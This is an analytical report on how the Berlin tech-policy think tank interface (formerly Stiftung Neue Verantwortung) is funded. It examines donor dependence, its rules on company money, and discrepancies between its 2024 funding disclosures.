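# How interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung) is funded, and whether its donors shape its research

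## Where the money comes from

interface is a think tank in Berlin that studies information technology and advises governments and parliaments on how to deal with it. Its full name is interface – Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe. Until 2024 it went by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), roughly "foundation for a new responsibility". Its researchers work on cybersecurity, online platforms, the governance of artificial intelligence, the semiconductor industry and state surveillance. They publish their papers free of charge, brief politicians and appear as experts before committees of the German parliament. Charitable foundations and governments pay for most of this, and some of the ministries that pay are also among the readers whom the researchers hope to persuade. Anyone who relies on the advice therefore has a reason to ask who funds it, and whether the donors have a hand in it.

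By its own account, interface began in 2008 as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), after the financial crisis, in the belief that government, business, academia and civil society had to work together on the problems of the time. Companies, including EnBW and Bosch, funded it in those years. In 2015 SNV turned to technology policy, and foundations and public bodies took over most of the funding. Its budget for 2016 was €1.2 million, and it had 20 sponsors, with non-profit foundations as the largest group. In January 2024 it announced its new name, explaining that no country can deal with the challenges of technology alone and that its staff already worked across Europe (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, 2024).

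interface has no endowment, although "Stiftung" in its former name means "foundation". It has always been a registered association, a legal form that needs no capital, and chose the word to stress that it was non-profit. Its annual accounts for 2025, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, list no shares, bonds or other financial investments, and interest for the year came to €82. interface had seven members in June 2026 and received no membership fees for 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), interface's entry in the German parliament's public register of organisations that contact lawmakers. At the end of 2025 it had €875,000 of its own capital, enough for a little over four months at that year's rate of spending, and it has to raise the rest of its money.

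### Kinds of funding

Core funding, also called unrestricted funding, is money the organisation may spend as it chooses. SNV's older tables call it institutional funding. Robert Bosch Stiftung, the charitable foundation that owns most of the engineering company Bosch, gave €100,000 of it in 2022. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023) describes that gift with a single German word meaning a donation of money.

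The same register entry has a long paragraph on each government grant, because each was restricted to an agreed project. One grant from the German Foreign Office paid for proposals on how states can turn diplomatic promises about conduct in cyberspace, such as the United Nations' eleven norms, into national policy.

The list of funders for 2024 on interface's *Financial Transparency* page includes a third label, "designated". interface uses it for money that goes to one or more of its programmes, but does not define it. Cybersecurity money from the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, carries this label, and Hewlett files its cybersecurity grants as general support for a programme rather than for an organisation. This suggests that researchers in a programme can use designated money fairly freely, without a fixed project. However, this interpretation is based on one donor's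 grants, and other donors may attach tighter conditions.

Fees are payment for commissioned work. Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, paid €18,644 in 2022 for a short study on security policy, and interface lists the foundation under fees in 2024. Corporate donations are gifts from companies, such as the €25,000 Siemens gave towards core funding in 2022. SNV capped each company's gift at 5% of its budget.

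### Income since 2019

The organisation publishes a table of its funders for each financial year. The earliest used here is Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Financial Transparency (2019)* (2021). It also produces annual accounts, including Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Gewinn- und Verlustrechnung* (2024), the profit and loss account for 2023 and 2022. The last column below is the sum of the operating income lines in those accounts.

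| Year | Income on the funding pages | Share from company donations | Operating income in the annual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €1.62m | 12% | – |
| 2020 | €2.14m | 2% | – |
| 2021 | €2.46m | 10% | – |
| 2022 | €2.01m | about 2% | €2.27m |
| 2023 | – | – | €2.52m |
| 2024 | €1.86m | 1% | €2.33m |
| 2025 | – | – | €2.37m |

For 2024 interface breaks its €1.86 million down further: 72% from charitable foundations, 19% from public grants, 5% from fees, 3% from other sources and 1% from companies. (The individual amounts in its list of 2024 funders do not add up to these totals, so none of them appears here.)

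The accounts and the funding page count income differently. The accounts show about €267,000 more for 2022 and about €472,000 more for 2024. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the accounts carry unspent donations over from one year to the next (€366,000 at the end of 2024). Within the accounts, income fell by about 8% from 2023 to 2024. Comparing the 2023 figure from the accounts with the 2024 figure from the funding page would wrongly suggest a drop of a quarter. From 2022 to 2025, income in the accounts stayed between €2.27 million and €2.52 million. interface spent almost all of it, and the largest annual surplus in that period was €16,083.

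Corporate donations vary the most from year to year. In 2019 five companies gave a total of €199,750, including €50,000 each from the household appliance maker BSH, IBM and the chemicals company LANXESS. In 2020 LANXESS was the only one of the five that still gave cash. Total corporate donations rose to €249,028 in 2021 and fell to €35,850 in 2022. Even at their highest, they were a small part of the budget. For most of the period the organisation could have lost all its corporate donors without much damage, but it could not have lost its foundation funding so easily.

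### Who paid for what

The tables for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in 2020, for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in 2021 and for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung in 2022 give a purpose for nearly every grant, as does the one for 2019. These were the main donors, with amounts in thousands of euros:

| Donor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | 318 | 379 | 306 | 324 | Core; data economy until 2021 |
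| Omidyar Network | – | 273 | – | – | Core |
| Robert Bosch Stiftung | 30 | 125 | 125 | 100 | Core; cybersecurity in 2019 |
| Hewlett Foundation | 183 | 162 | 237 | 181 | Cybersecurity |
| Open Society Foundations | 207 | 223 | 395 | 112 | Surveillance and digital rights; disinformation |
| Stiftung Mercator | 144 | 66 | 128 | 348 | AI; in 2022 data science, platforms and chips |
| German Foreign Office | 94 | 172 | 219 | 137 | AI and foreign policy; chips; cyber norms |

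Donors tended to fund particular subjects. Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy of the financier George Soros, paid for a network of people who oversee Europe's intelligence services and for a study of disinformation in Germany. Hewlett mainly funded work on cybersecurity, with some on disinformation in the earlier years. Stiftung Mercator, a private foundation in Essen, funded a unit for AI analysis and, alongside the Foreign Office, work on AI in foreign policy. Datev Stiftung Zukunft and Evonik Stiftung were smaller core donors. Datev gave €60,000 in most years, and Evonik gave €25,000 every year.

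SNV developed its semiconductor research with government money. The German Foreign Office supported it in 2020, as did Sweden's foreign ministry (€44,728), the Dutch economics ministry (€16,452) and Finland (€828). By 2022 the Dutch contribution had grown to €97,539. The Lobbyregister entry for that year describes the projects the Dutch ministry and the Foreign Office funded. For the Dutch, SNV was to map the global chip supply chain, work out Europe's place in it, judge which dependencies endangered competitiveness or national security, and recommend what Europe should do. The Foreign Office's project covered similar ground and was to end in recommendations for the German government. Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, first appears in the table in 2022, for chips and AI.

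Other public bodies funded work less like a typical policy paper. The German government's commissioner for culture and media paid €186,078 in 2022 for work on how outsiders could audit the recommendation systems of internet platforms. GIZ, Germany's development agency, paid €94,428 for one-day exercises in which officials and others from a partner country chose a strategy against a large cyber incident as it unfolded.

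### Dependence on large donors

SNV described its model as mixed finance from as many donors as possible. It had 22 donors in 2019, 24 in 2020 and 38 in 2021, but many of them gave a few thousand euros. In 2021, the five largest donors supplied 54% of its income.

Counting donors by name can understate how much of the budget comes from one source. In 2020, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung listed Luminate (€378,878, or 18% of the budget) and Omidyar Network (€273,473, or 13%) as two donors. Both get their money from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and together they gave €652,351 of €2,140,593, or 30%.

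Omidyar Network and Luminate provided an even larger share of SNV's core funding. SNV labelled about €533,000 of that year's grants and donations, a quarter of its income, as purely institutional, and Omidyar Network alone supplied just over half of that. Luminate's money covered both core funding and research on the data economy, but the table doesn't show how it was divided. Depending on the split, the two donors provided between 51% and 72% of the money SNV could spend as it chose. In 2022, when Omidyar Network was no longer a donor, Luminate alone provided 59% of the purely institutional money.

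Funding from large donors can also fall quickly. Omidyar Network does not appear in the 2021 table and Luminate gave less, so their combined funding fell by about €347,000 in a year. SNV's income still rose, because Open Society Foundations gave €172,000 more than the year before and companies gave €199,000 more. Funding from Open Society Foundations then fell by 72%, from €394,500 in 2021 to €111,760 in 2022. SNV's total income fell by €458,000 that year, because company donations also dropped and a grant from the German Research Foundation shrank from €180,000 to €17,000.

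Stiftung Mercator gave €220,000 more in 2022, which replaced over three quarters of the funding lost from Open Society Foundations. In 2021 the Open Society money had covered core costs, disinformation research and the intelligence oversight network, but by 2022 it covered only the network. Mercator's increase went to data science, platform regulation and chips. The organisation therefore lost some freedom in how it spent its money, and researchers who depended on the old grants could not simply draw on the new ones.

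Since then Mercator has become interface's most important donor. According to the Lobbyregister, which publishes amounts in bands, interface received between €1.61 million and €1.62 million in donations in 2025. Mercator gave between €890,000 and €900,000 of this, or about 55%. Its share in 2024 was 42% or 43%, according to the Lobbyregister's earlier *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Mercator's 2025 gift was about 38% of all operating income in that year's accounts, which includes government grants and fees. That is a larger share than the two Omidyar donors gave in 2020, although the two figures are not calculated in quite the same way. The money pays for work on data science, technology and geopolitics, platforms and AI, as well as core costs, so losing it would affect most of the organisation at once. The only other donor that gave more than a tenth of 2025 donations was Carl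 Zeiss Stiftung, with €260,000 to €270,000 for research on skilled workers in Germany's and Europe's AI industry.

### Why core money matters

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung wrote of its 2019 budget that it mainly raised money for specific projects, most of them lasting one to three years. Many of its costs continue after a project ends. Salaries and social contributions made up 78% of spending in 2024, and about a third of that year's budget went to management, finance, personnel and general communications, which are needed regardless of which projects are running. If a researcher's project grant ends six months before the next one starts, the organisation needs core funding to cover the gap, or the researcher leaves and their expertise is lost. Core funding also lets staff start work on subjects that no donor has yet agreed to fund, so it matters for independence as well as solvency.

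Other groups in the field have the same difficulty. In early 2023 the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from 14 foundations, asked the organisations it supports about their finances. The Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports that they most wanted core funding over several years, and that some had to offer staff short and nearly precarious contracts without it. They relied heavily on Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core funding. All three also gave core funding to SNV in 2021. The survey was voluntary and the answers self-reported, and the Fund has an interest in finding unmet need because it raises money to meet it. Still, its warning that the field was vulnerable if those foundations changed their priorities fits what had already happened to SNV's grant from Open Society Foundations.

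The Hewlett Foundation has made longer commitments. In March 2022 it awarded SNV $500,000 over 36 months for its "CyberSecurity Hub", according to the foundation's page for that grant, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung* (2022). In February 2023 it added $150,000 for the same purpose, also over 36 months (Hewlett Foundation, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung*, 2023). Spread evenly, the two grants come to about $217,000 a year while they overlap, enough to employ a small team without reapplying every year. Hewlett's stated aim was to make SNV a lasting institution for European and transatlantic cybersecurity policy.

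The Hewlett Foundation also gave SNV 27 months of general operating support, which it could use for anything. According to the foundation's page for this grant, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung*, SNV was working to become a European think tank with influence beyond Germany. Such a move is hard to pay for with project grants, because a ministry that wants a study of chip supply chains has little reason to finance a new name or recruitment in other countries. But general support runs out too, and if the terms of the cybersecurity grants began when Hewlett awarded them, the larger one ended in March 2025 and the smaller in February 2026.

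## The rules on donor independence, and cases that test them

interface makes one promise that covers all its funders and has three further rules for companies. The promise is that funders have no influence over the topics interface chooses, the methods its experts use, the proposals they develop or the positions they take in public debate. No company may give more than 5% of the budget, and company money may not pay for individual projects. interface also generally refuses money from companies directly affected by its work.

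Stiftung Neue Verantwortung made almost the same promise when it published its 2019 funders, and called it "content independence". The risk is that a donor could use its money to get a friendly conclusion or keep an awkward subject off the agenda. The promise is hard to check because outsiders can't tell whether a researcher softened a paragraph with a donor in mind, even if the accounts show what share of the budget that donor gave. Neither version names a person who enforces the promise or explains what staff should do if a funder pressures them.

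SNV said its staff found new research questions through existing projects and conversations with outside experts, and that it then asked foundations and public bodies to fund the research. If staff follow that order, donors do not write the questions, but they still decide whether to fund the research.

The rules for companies are more specific, so it is easier to see whether the organisation has kept them.

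### The 5% limit

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) already had this limit around 2016, when its 14 business donors included Allianz, KPMG and IBM. The limit is meant to keep SNV from depending on any one company. A donor at the limit pays for about 18 days of the year's work, so SNV could afford to lose that donor rather than change a paper to keep it.

The largest cash donation from a company stayed well below the limit in each of these years:

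| Year | 5% of the budget | Largest company donation | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €80,800 | BSH, IBM and LANXESS, €50,000 each | 3.1% |
| 2020 | €107,000 | LANXESS, €50,000 | 2.3% |
| 2021 | €123,200 | Avast, €83,014 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | €100,300 | Siemens, €25,000 | 1.2% |
| 2024 | €92,800 | Siemens, €25,000 | 1.3% |

Avast, a Czech antivirus company, came closest to the limit. Its donation would have slightly exceeded it in 2019, when the budget was a third smaller.

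The limit applies to each company separately, so there is no cap on what companies give in total. Companies supplied 20% of SNV's money around 2016 but 1% in 2024, so the lack of a total cap matters little now.

Free office space is harder to check against the limit. Around 2016 Beisheim Holding, which owned SNV's building on Potsdamer Platz in central Berlin, donated the rent. SNV's later tables list Immago AG as providing premises until September 2021, but give no value for them. For comparison, interface spent €197,120 in 2024 on rent, hardware and office supplies. If the free offices were worth even half that in 2019, they would have exceeded that year's limit. The comparison is rough, since rents and staff numbers change, but it means the cash figures alone cannot show that SNV always kept to the limit.

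Foundations can give interface any amount. Stiftung Mercator's gift in 2025 was about seven and a half times what a company could have given that year. The limit on companies is about dependence, and interface depends far more on Mercator than on Siemens. One can defend exempting foundations because they usually have no product that interface's proposals might regulate, but that defence is about donors' motives rather than dependence. A 5% cap for everyone would require at least 20 donors, and in 2021 SNV got more than half its income from five.

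### Company money for individual projects

A company that pays for a single study can choose its question, and that may be enough to serve the company's interests. A chipmaker, for example, would welcome a report on how governments could best subsidise chip factories, even if the researchers wrote it freely. One speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025), a discussion transcript, argued that the form of funding shapes a think tank's autonomy more than who the funder is. The speaker said short-term project money leaves staff too little time to develop their own research agenda. On that view, project grants from ministries and foundations carry a similar risk, but SNV and interface bar only companies from making them.

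The wording of the ban has changed. On its pages from 2019 to 2022, SNV asked companies to donate to the organisation as a whole and ruled out company funding for any "specific topic or project". On the 2020 page, it added a narrower sentence excluding company funding for individual projects within its thematic fields. interface now rules out company funding only for individual projects.

Two donors in the 2021 table, Avast and HiSolutions, raise doubts. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) assigned Avast's €83,014 to digital rights and €10,000 from HiSolutions, a Berlin IT security consultancy, to international cybersecurity policy, whereas it listed the cash gifts from IBM, Siemens, KPMG and LANXESS as support for the organisation. In 2022, HiSolutions gave to cybersecurity policy again (SNV misprinted the amount), and the consultancy Accenture gave €850 to the same programme. interface's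 list for 2024 shows another €10,000 from HiSolutions for that programme.

Perhaps a programme does not count as a project, and HiSolutions may support cybersecurity research in general without choosing a particular paper. On that reading, the 2024 gift complies with interface's current rule. Funding a programme still does not fit the rule SNV published alongside its 2021 table, because digital rights is a topic in the ordinary sense of the word, and neither gift went to the organisation as a whole.

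Unless SNV made a mistake in its donor table, the 2021 money came from Avast the company rather than its charitable foundation, to which the ban would not apply. SNV listed "Avast" among its corporate donors, but listed two other companies' foundations, Evonik Stiftung and Datev Stiftung Zukunft, among the non-profits. Avast's foundation already existed, since Avast (2021) reported setting it up in December 2020. But even if the foundation had given the money, that would not explain HiSolutions' gift.

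It is also possible that Avast and HiSolutions attached no conditions in 2021 and SNV itself decided where to spend the money. The table's column heading, "Allocation of Funds", fits either explanation. This explanation is weaker for 2024, because interface marked HiSolutions' gift as designated and Siemens's as unrestricted.

SNV therefore probably broke the wording of its own rule in 2021, though there is no sign that either company chose a study or saw a draft. Avast's gift was a third of all company donations that year, but the German Research Foundation gave more than twice as much for digital rights work.

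The ban also does not apply to business interests that are not companies. In 2021 two associations, one for medium-sized businesses and one for cooperatives, gave €12,500 for work on the data economy. Datev Stiftung Zukunft's €92,500 went partly to the same subject. SNV counted all three as non-profit organisations, so it could accept their money for a specific topic.

### Companies affected by the research

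Researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that helps pay their salaries, even if its gift is small and unrestricted. interface has published two versions of its rule to address this conflict of interest. On its finance page, it says that it "generally" takes no financial support from companies directly affected by its work. On its about page, it omits "generally" and says that it takes none from companies directly affected by the policies it addresses. A single gift from such a company would break the about page's version but could count as an exception under the finance page's version. interface does not publish a list of exceptions.

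The rule seems to be recent. It does not appear on SNV's funding pages for 2019 to 2022, the last of which cannot have been published before 2023. On an old about page, SNV cites its mix of foundations, public funds and businesses as the guarantee of its independence and does not mention refusing any donor. interface therefore probably first published the rule in 2024 or later, after the change of name. SNV may have turned down affected companies before then, but its funding pages did not commit it to doing so.

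IBM gave €50,000 in 2019 and again in 2021, and the German branch of Hewlett-Packard, which is a separate donor from the Hewlett Foundation, gave €20,000 in 2019. SNV was working on AI and cybersecurity in 2019 and had added semiconductors by 2021. IBM had business interests in all three, and Hewlett-Packard sold computers whose security and supply chains were part of the same debates. Accepting IBM's money today would be hard to reconcile with interface's rule, but SNV broke no published rule when it did so. Neither company appears among the donors for 2022 or 2024.

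Avast's gift also came before the rule. Privacy First, a campaign group that backs a lawsuit against Avast, says the company sold data on what its users did on their computers. The group reports that the Czech privacy regulator found in March 2023 that Avast had breached European data protection law, and fined it about €13.7 million. The US Federal Trade Commission later ordered Avast to pay $16.5 million. A company with that record has an obvious stake in research on digital rights. In SNV's defence, the regulators acted after the donation, and much of SNV's digital rights work was about government surveillance.

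Siemens is a better test because it still funds interface. It provided €25,000 of core funding in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Siemens and HiSolutions are the only companies in *Thank you to our supporters*, interface's list for 2026.

It is unclear whether Siemens is "directly affected", because interface has not defined the phrase. According to the Lobbyregister, interface has lobbied on the German law that implements NIS-2, an EU directive on cybersecurity duties for companies in many sectors. It also wants minimum energy efficiency standards for large AI computing clusters, and binding checks on whether the electricity grid can cope with them. Siemens makes equipment for factories, electricity networks and data centres, so these rules are relevant to its business. But if that makes a company "directly affected", nearly every large company in Europe is, and interface could hardly take money from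 any of them.

A narrower reading would cover only companies that a proposal targets, such as a social media company in a paper on platform regulation. Read that way, the rule probably doesn't exclude Siemens. interface presumably means something like this, since it publishes the rule and Siemens's name on the same page.

The donation from HiSolutions is the hardest of interface's current company donations to reconcile with the about page. HiSolutions sells advice on IT security, and demand for that advice depends partly on the laws that interface's cybersecurity researchers try to influence. Its donation goes to those same researchers. At €10,000, or about half a per cent of the 2024 budget, the sum is too small to give HiSolutions much leverage, but the rule has no minimum amount.

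### Paid work for consultancies

Companies also pay interface fees. In 2022 the consultancy GOPA paid SNV €15,600 for a "China Semiconductor Observatory", and Rhodium, a US research firm known for its work on China, paid €7,188 for research on technology supply chains. For 2024, interface lists €47,000 from GOPA and €39,000 from Rhodium, both for its chip programme. If the 2024 list is right on this point, the two firms together paid more than twice as much as companies donated that year.

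Customers pay fees for specific work. GOPA is unlikely to have paid for an observatory of Chinese chips and let SNV study something else instead. interface counts fee payers among its funders, so its promise that funders have no influence over topics cannot be literally true of this work. Its researchers may still control their methods and conclusions, but that depends on contracts that interface does not publish.

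The company rules do not settle much here. The 5% limit mentions only donations. Read literally, the ban on company money for individual projects would forbid all commissioned work for companies, so interface evidently means donations there too. The rule on affected companies is broader and covers "any form of financial support", which could include fees. Chip policy does not obviously affect a consultancy, but it might affect the consultancy's client. If GOPA was working for a government, for instance, the money was ultimately public. If its client was a chipmaker, the fee would raise the concern the rule is meant to address. interface names only the consultancies, so readers cannot tell who the clients were.

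Agora Energiewende, a German energy policy think tank, avoids these problems with a simpler rule. It takes no money from companies and does no commissioned research. interface gets so little from company donations that it could probably afford to refuse them, but giving up fees for commissioned research would cost it more.

### Funders' people on the advisory board

interface's about page lists ten people on its advisory board. They include Ben Scott of Luminate, Wolfgang Rohe of Stiftung Mercator and Christian Bär of DATEV, the software company whose foundation gives interface core funding. Klaus Landefeld comes from eco, the internet industry's association. The rule on affected companies is about money, so it does not keep industry representatives off the board.

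How much these ties matter depends on the advisory board's powers. interface says its members and managing board are responsible for running the organisation and setting its strategy, and it mentions no task for the advisory board. German law requires an association to have a members' meeting and a managing board, while an advisory board has only the powers the association's statutes give it. Unless interface's statutes provide otherwise, Rohe and Scott can give advice but cannot veto a paper or dismiss the director.

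Formal control appears to lie elsewhere. The managing board consists of one person, the executive director Anna Wohlfarth. The about page lists nine members, including two national academy organisations and Germany's Olympic sports confederation, and none of the nine appears as a donor in the funding tables for 2019 to 2022 or in the 2024 list. The page may be out of date, since the Lobbyregister listed only seven members in June 2026, and its list of advisory board members could be out of date too. In 2015, the managing board proposed SNV's turn to technology and an executive committee approved it.

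Even without a vote, someone from Mercator, the largest donor, can influence next year's plans, because a director would be unwise to ignore their advice. But most of that influence comes from the grant, and Mercator would have it without a seat. interface doesn't seem to give seats in return for large grants, since the Hewlett Foundation and Open Society Foundations have both given large sums and neither has anyone on the current board. Mercator had a much stronger position at Agora Energiewende, a think tank it founded with the European Climate Foundation. The two foundations were its shareholders until April 2021.

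## What is disclosed, and whether the figures agree

interface publishes its finances in three places: a funding page on its website, its entry in the Lobbyregister and its annual accounts. It prepares all three itself, so agreement between them is a sign of consistent bookkeeping but not outside confirmation. In September 2026 the funding page still showed 2024, although interface had already filed its accounts and register figures for 2025. For 2024, the funding page and the register disagree so much that they point to different largest donors.

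### What each record shows

The funding page has the most detail about donors. It lists 27 funders for 2024, with the programme each one supported, whether the money was restricted, and the amount to the nearest thousand euros. The smallest amount is €1,000, from Open Forum Europe.

The register entry covers fewer donors but describes public grants more fully. The lobbying law, *Konsolidierte Fassung des Lobbyregistergesetzes (LobbyRG)* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024), requires organisations to update their financial information within six months of the end of the financial year. They must name each public body that gave more than €10,000, describe what the money was for, and give the amount in a €10,000 band. For gifts, they must report a yearly total but name only donors that gave both more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that total.

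The funding page describes the purpose of the German Foreign Office's 2024 money only as "Cybersecurity Policy". In the Lobbyregister, interface describes two projects, one on UN cyber norms and one on assessing China's cyber operations. The entry also lists the laws and policies interface tries to influence, the papers it sent and who received them. According to the latest entry, interface sent the Foreign Office and others a paper in March 2026 on how the EU should use a new UN forum on cybersecurity. The Foreign Office had given interface between €260,000 and €270,000 in 2025, partly to follow UN talks on cybersecurity. It is not improper to advise a ministry that pays for research, but a reader would want to know about this kind of overlap.

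The register rules changed in March 2024. Before then, organisations could decline to give financial details, according to *Handreichung* (2023), Allianz Rechtssicherheit's guide for German civil society groups. The new law removed that option and clarified that foundation grants count as gifts. The specialist publisher IWW reports that it also lowered the threshold for reporting public grants from €20,000 to €10,000 and introduced reporting of the yearly total of gifts.

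SNV's Lobbyregister entry for 2022 shows how little the old rules could reveal. SNV named Datev Stiftung Zukunft, Evonik Stiftung, Robert Bosch Stiftung and Siemens as donors but left out Stiftung Mercator, Luminate and the Hewlett Foundation, although each had given more than any of the four it named. SNV may have thought that grants from these three did not count as gifts under the old, vaguer definition.

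Under the new rules, Mercator is among the named donors and Siemens is not, because Siemens's €25,000 is far below 10% of all gifts. In 2024 that threshold was about €137,000 and interface's own 5% limit on a company's donation was about €93,000, so a company that kept to the limit would not have been named. Anyone who wants to check whether interface follows its rules on company money has to rely on the funding page.

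The annual accounts do not list interface's donors, but they show its spending, assets and liabilities. At the end of 2025, interface had €1.29 million in gifts that it might have to repay, which is more than its own capital. This may be routine, since donors commonly want unspent project money returned. Still, being able to reclaim a grant gives a donor more leverage, and the accounts do not include the conditions for repayment.

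interface's accounts consist only of a balance sheet and a profit and loss account, without explanatory notes, so readers have to work out for themselves how it treats a grant that covers several years. HIIG (2026), a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, publishes notes with its accounts that set out the accounting rules it follows. The comparison is a little unfair, because HIIG is a limited company, while interface is an association and SNV stated in 2023 that commercial law did not require it to publish accounts.

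None of the three records includes grant agreements, which would show whether a funder approved the research questions, had a right to see drafts or could end the grant early. interface also does not list the offers it refused, which would be the best evidence that its rule on affected companies has ever cost it money. Nor does it list its unsuccessful applications. If donors repeatedly turned down a subject, that would affect what interface studies but would not appear in a table of grants.

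### The 2024 figures

The funding page summarizes income for 2024 and, further down, lists the funders. The two totals should match, but the list adds up to about €869,000 more than the summary.

| 2024 income | Summary on the funding page | List of funders on the same page | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from foundations and companies | €1,370,565 | €2,022,000 | €1.37m to €1.38m |
| Public grants | €350,071 | €456,000 | €340,000 to €360,000 |
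| Fees | €87,613 | €241,000 | no amount required |
| Other | €47,958 | €6,000 | no amount required |
| Total | €1,856,207 | €2,725,000 | – |

The summary agrees with the register on both gifts and public grants, but the list agrees on neither. The list's total also exceeds the €2.33 million of income in the annual accounts by more than rounding can explain.

The amounts for individual donors differ even more:

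| Donor, 2024 | List of funders | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Mercator | €305,000 | €580,000 to €590,000 |
| Carl Zeiss Stiftung | €32,000 | €180,000 to €190,000 |
| Federal culture commissioner | €346,000 | €190,000 to €200,000 |
| German Foreign Office | €110,000 | €150,000 to €160,000 |
| Hewlett Foundation | €606,000 | not named |
| Luminate | €350,000 | not named |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | €219,000 | not named |
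| Open Society Foundations | €139,000 | not named |

If the last four donors had given the amounts on the list, interface would have had to name each of them in the register, because each amount is more than 10% of all gifts. If the register is right, none of them gave more than €138,000.

It is possible that interface forgot to name them, but that would not be enough to reconcile the figures. Once Mercator and Carl Zeiss Stiftung are subtracted from the register's total, between €590,000 and €620,000 remains for all other donors. On the list, Hewlett's two grants alone come to €606,000, and Luminate's €350,000 would not fit beside them. (The list attributes Hewlett's money to the foundation "and Consortium", so other donors may have contributed to it, but that doesn't change the total.)

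The difference between the list and the register affects how one judges interface's independence. Hewlett is the largest funder on the list, with 22% of the money, and Mercator is fourth, but in the register Mercator is far ahead of every other donor. The five largest funders of 2024 named on the funding page match the list. They include Hewlett, Luminate and Coefficient Giving but not Carl Zeiss Stiftung or the Foreign Office, which are both in the top five by the register's figures.

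The share of core funding is just as uncertain. According to the list, 46% of interface's money was unrestricted, most of it from Hewlett and Luminate. If those amounts are wrong for 2024, the 46% is wrong too. The summary has no alternative figure because it does not separate core funding from project money.

The mismatch also casts doubt on some of the company payments. The list shows €86,000 in fees from GOPA and Rhodium together, which would leave less than €2,000 of the summary's total for the eight other clients. Siemens's gift alone equals the summary's €25,000 in corporate donations, which would leave nothing for HiSolutions. These payments may well be genuine but belong to a different year.

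### Possible explanations

interface does not explain the mismatch on its funding page, so the reasons considered here are inferences.

A difference in categories, such as counting grants as fees, is unlikely to explain why Hewlett and Luminate are missing from the register's gifts. The summary shows only about €136,000 in fees and other income combined, far less than their grants. Allianz Rechtssicherheit also explicitly lists foundation money among the gifts that organisations have to report.

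Timing is a more plausible explanation. If a foundation pays for three years of work at once, interface can count the whole sum in the year it arrives or spread it over the years in which it spends the money. It probably does the first in the register and the second in its accounts. For 2025, gifts and public grants in the register come to between €1.87 million and €1.89 million, while the accounts show €2.27 million under the heading that covers them. Unspent donations on the balance sheet fell from €366,000 to zero during the year, which is close to the difference between the two totals.

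The list's total matches neither the income in the accounts nor the summary, and timing alone cannot explain this. A list of money spent in 2024 should add up to roughly the income in the accounts, and a list of money received should add up to the summary.

The list may instead be left over from 2023, as the headline figure in the page's spending section clearly is. That headline gives total expenses of €2,508,000, which is within €600 of total spending in the 2023 accounts published by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The table beneath it adds up to €2,311,899, which matches the 2024 accounts to the euro.

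Several amounts on the list would also make more sense as 2023 figures. The €241,000 in fees is well above the €133,000 in the 2024 accounts but close to what SNV earned from commissioned work in 2023, which was roughly €255,000 after adjusting for unfinished projects. Carl Zeiss Stiftung does not appear in the 2022 table, so its €32,000 could be the start of a grant that grew to over €180,000 in 2024 and over €260,000 in 2025. Hewlett's €135,000 for cybersecurity is about the euro value of its $150,000 award of February 2023, though Hewlett may have paid that award in instalments.

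SNV had made similar mistakes before, on its funding page for 2022. The page kept the previous year's introduction above the new table, with the budget, number of funders and largest donors for 2021. It listed HiSolutions' donation as €31,014.10, but the company donations add up to the stated total of €35,850 only if HiSolutions gave €10,000. It also gave the share from company donations as 10%, which was the 2021 figure, instead of 1.8%.

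The main objection to the 2023 explanation is that the list does not match the 2023 accounts either, which show €2.52 million of income, about €206,000 less than the list. The figures would fit better if the list showed money received in 2023. Its total could be higher than the accounts if donors paid in advance that year, and interface could then have spent the surplus in 2024 and 2025, when its accounts show more income than it received. This is the most likely explanation, but it requires two assumptions, and interface has published nothing that confirms it.

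A register entry with 2023 figures would be a good check on the list, since it would have to include Hewlett and Luminate if they gave as much as the list shows. But the law keeps superseded entries public for only 18 months.

### How good the disclosure is

The funding page gives much more detail than the register requires. For 2024, interface was legally required to name only two private donors and two public bodies. It published 27 names, including small clients and companies, and said what each paid for. Many of the questions about HiSolutions, Avast and the consultancies arise only because SNV and interface chose to publish those payments.

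SNV's figures for 2022 were also much more consistent than its misprints suggest. The amounts from foundations, public bodies and paying clients add up to the printed total to within a cent, and the bands given in that year's register entry for eight funders all match the table. But in 2024, none of the four funders named in the register matches the list.

The 2024 errors are much more serious than a misprinted donation of €10,000. They concern the largest donors, and interface had still not corrected them in September 2026, although it had reported very different amounts to parliament. They don't look like an attempt to hide donors, because every donor named in the register is also on the list, and the list probably overstates the American foundations' gifts for 2024.

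For 2024, the register is the better guide to how much interface depended on Mercator, and the summary to its overall mix of income. The list is still useful for seeing who has funded interface and for which programmes, but its amounts for that year are not reliable. interface could resolve most of the discrepancies by publishing a corrected list, in which gifts from foundations and companies should add up to about €1.37 million.

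## Open Philanthropy's money and the choice of research topics

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded SNV €390,528, or about $444,000. According to its grant page, *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung — AI Policy Analysis*, the money was for data-driven reports on where AI specialists move and on the global microchip supply chain. Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, which it groups with biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as "Global Catastrophic Risks".

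The page does not explain why a funder worried about catastrophes would pay for data on jobs and chip factories, but the data may help predict which countries will build the most advanced AI systems, and how soon. Building them takes huge numbers of specialised chips and people with rare skills, so it helps to know where both are. Chips may also give governments a way to control AI, because so few companies can make them. *Who is funding the chips of the future?*, an SNV study by Hess, Denkena and colleagues (2023), explains that US chip designers rely on Taiwanese factories, which need over 50 types of equipment, and that sometimes only one company in the world can supply an input. A government can restrict exports at such a bottleneck.

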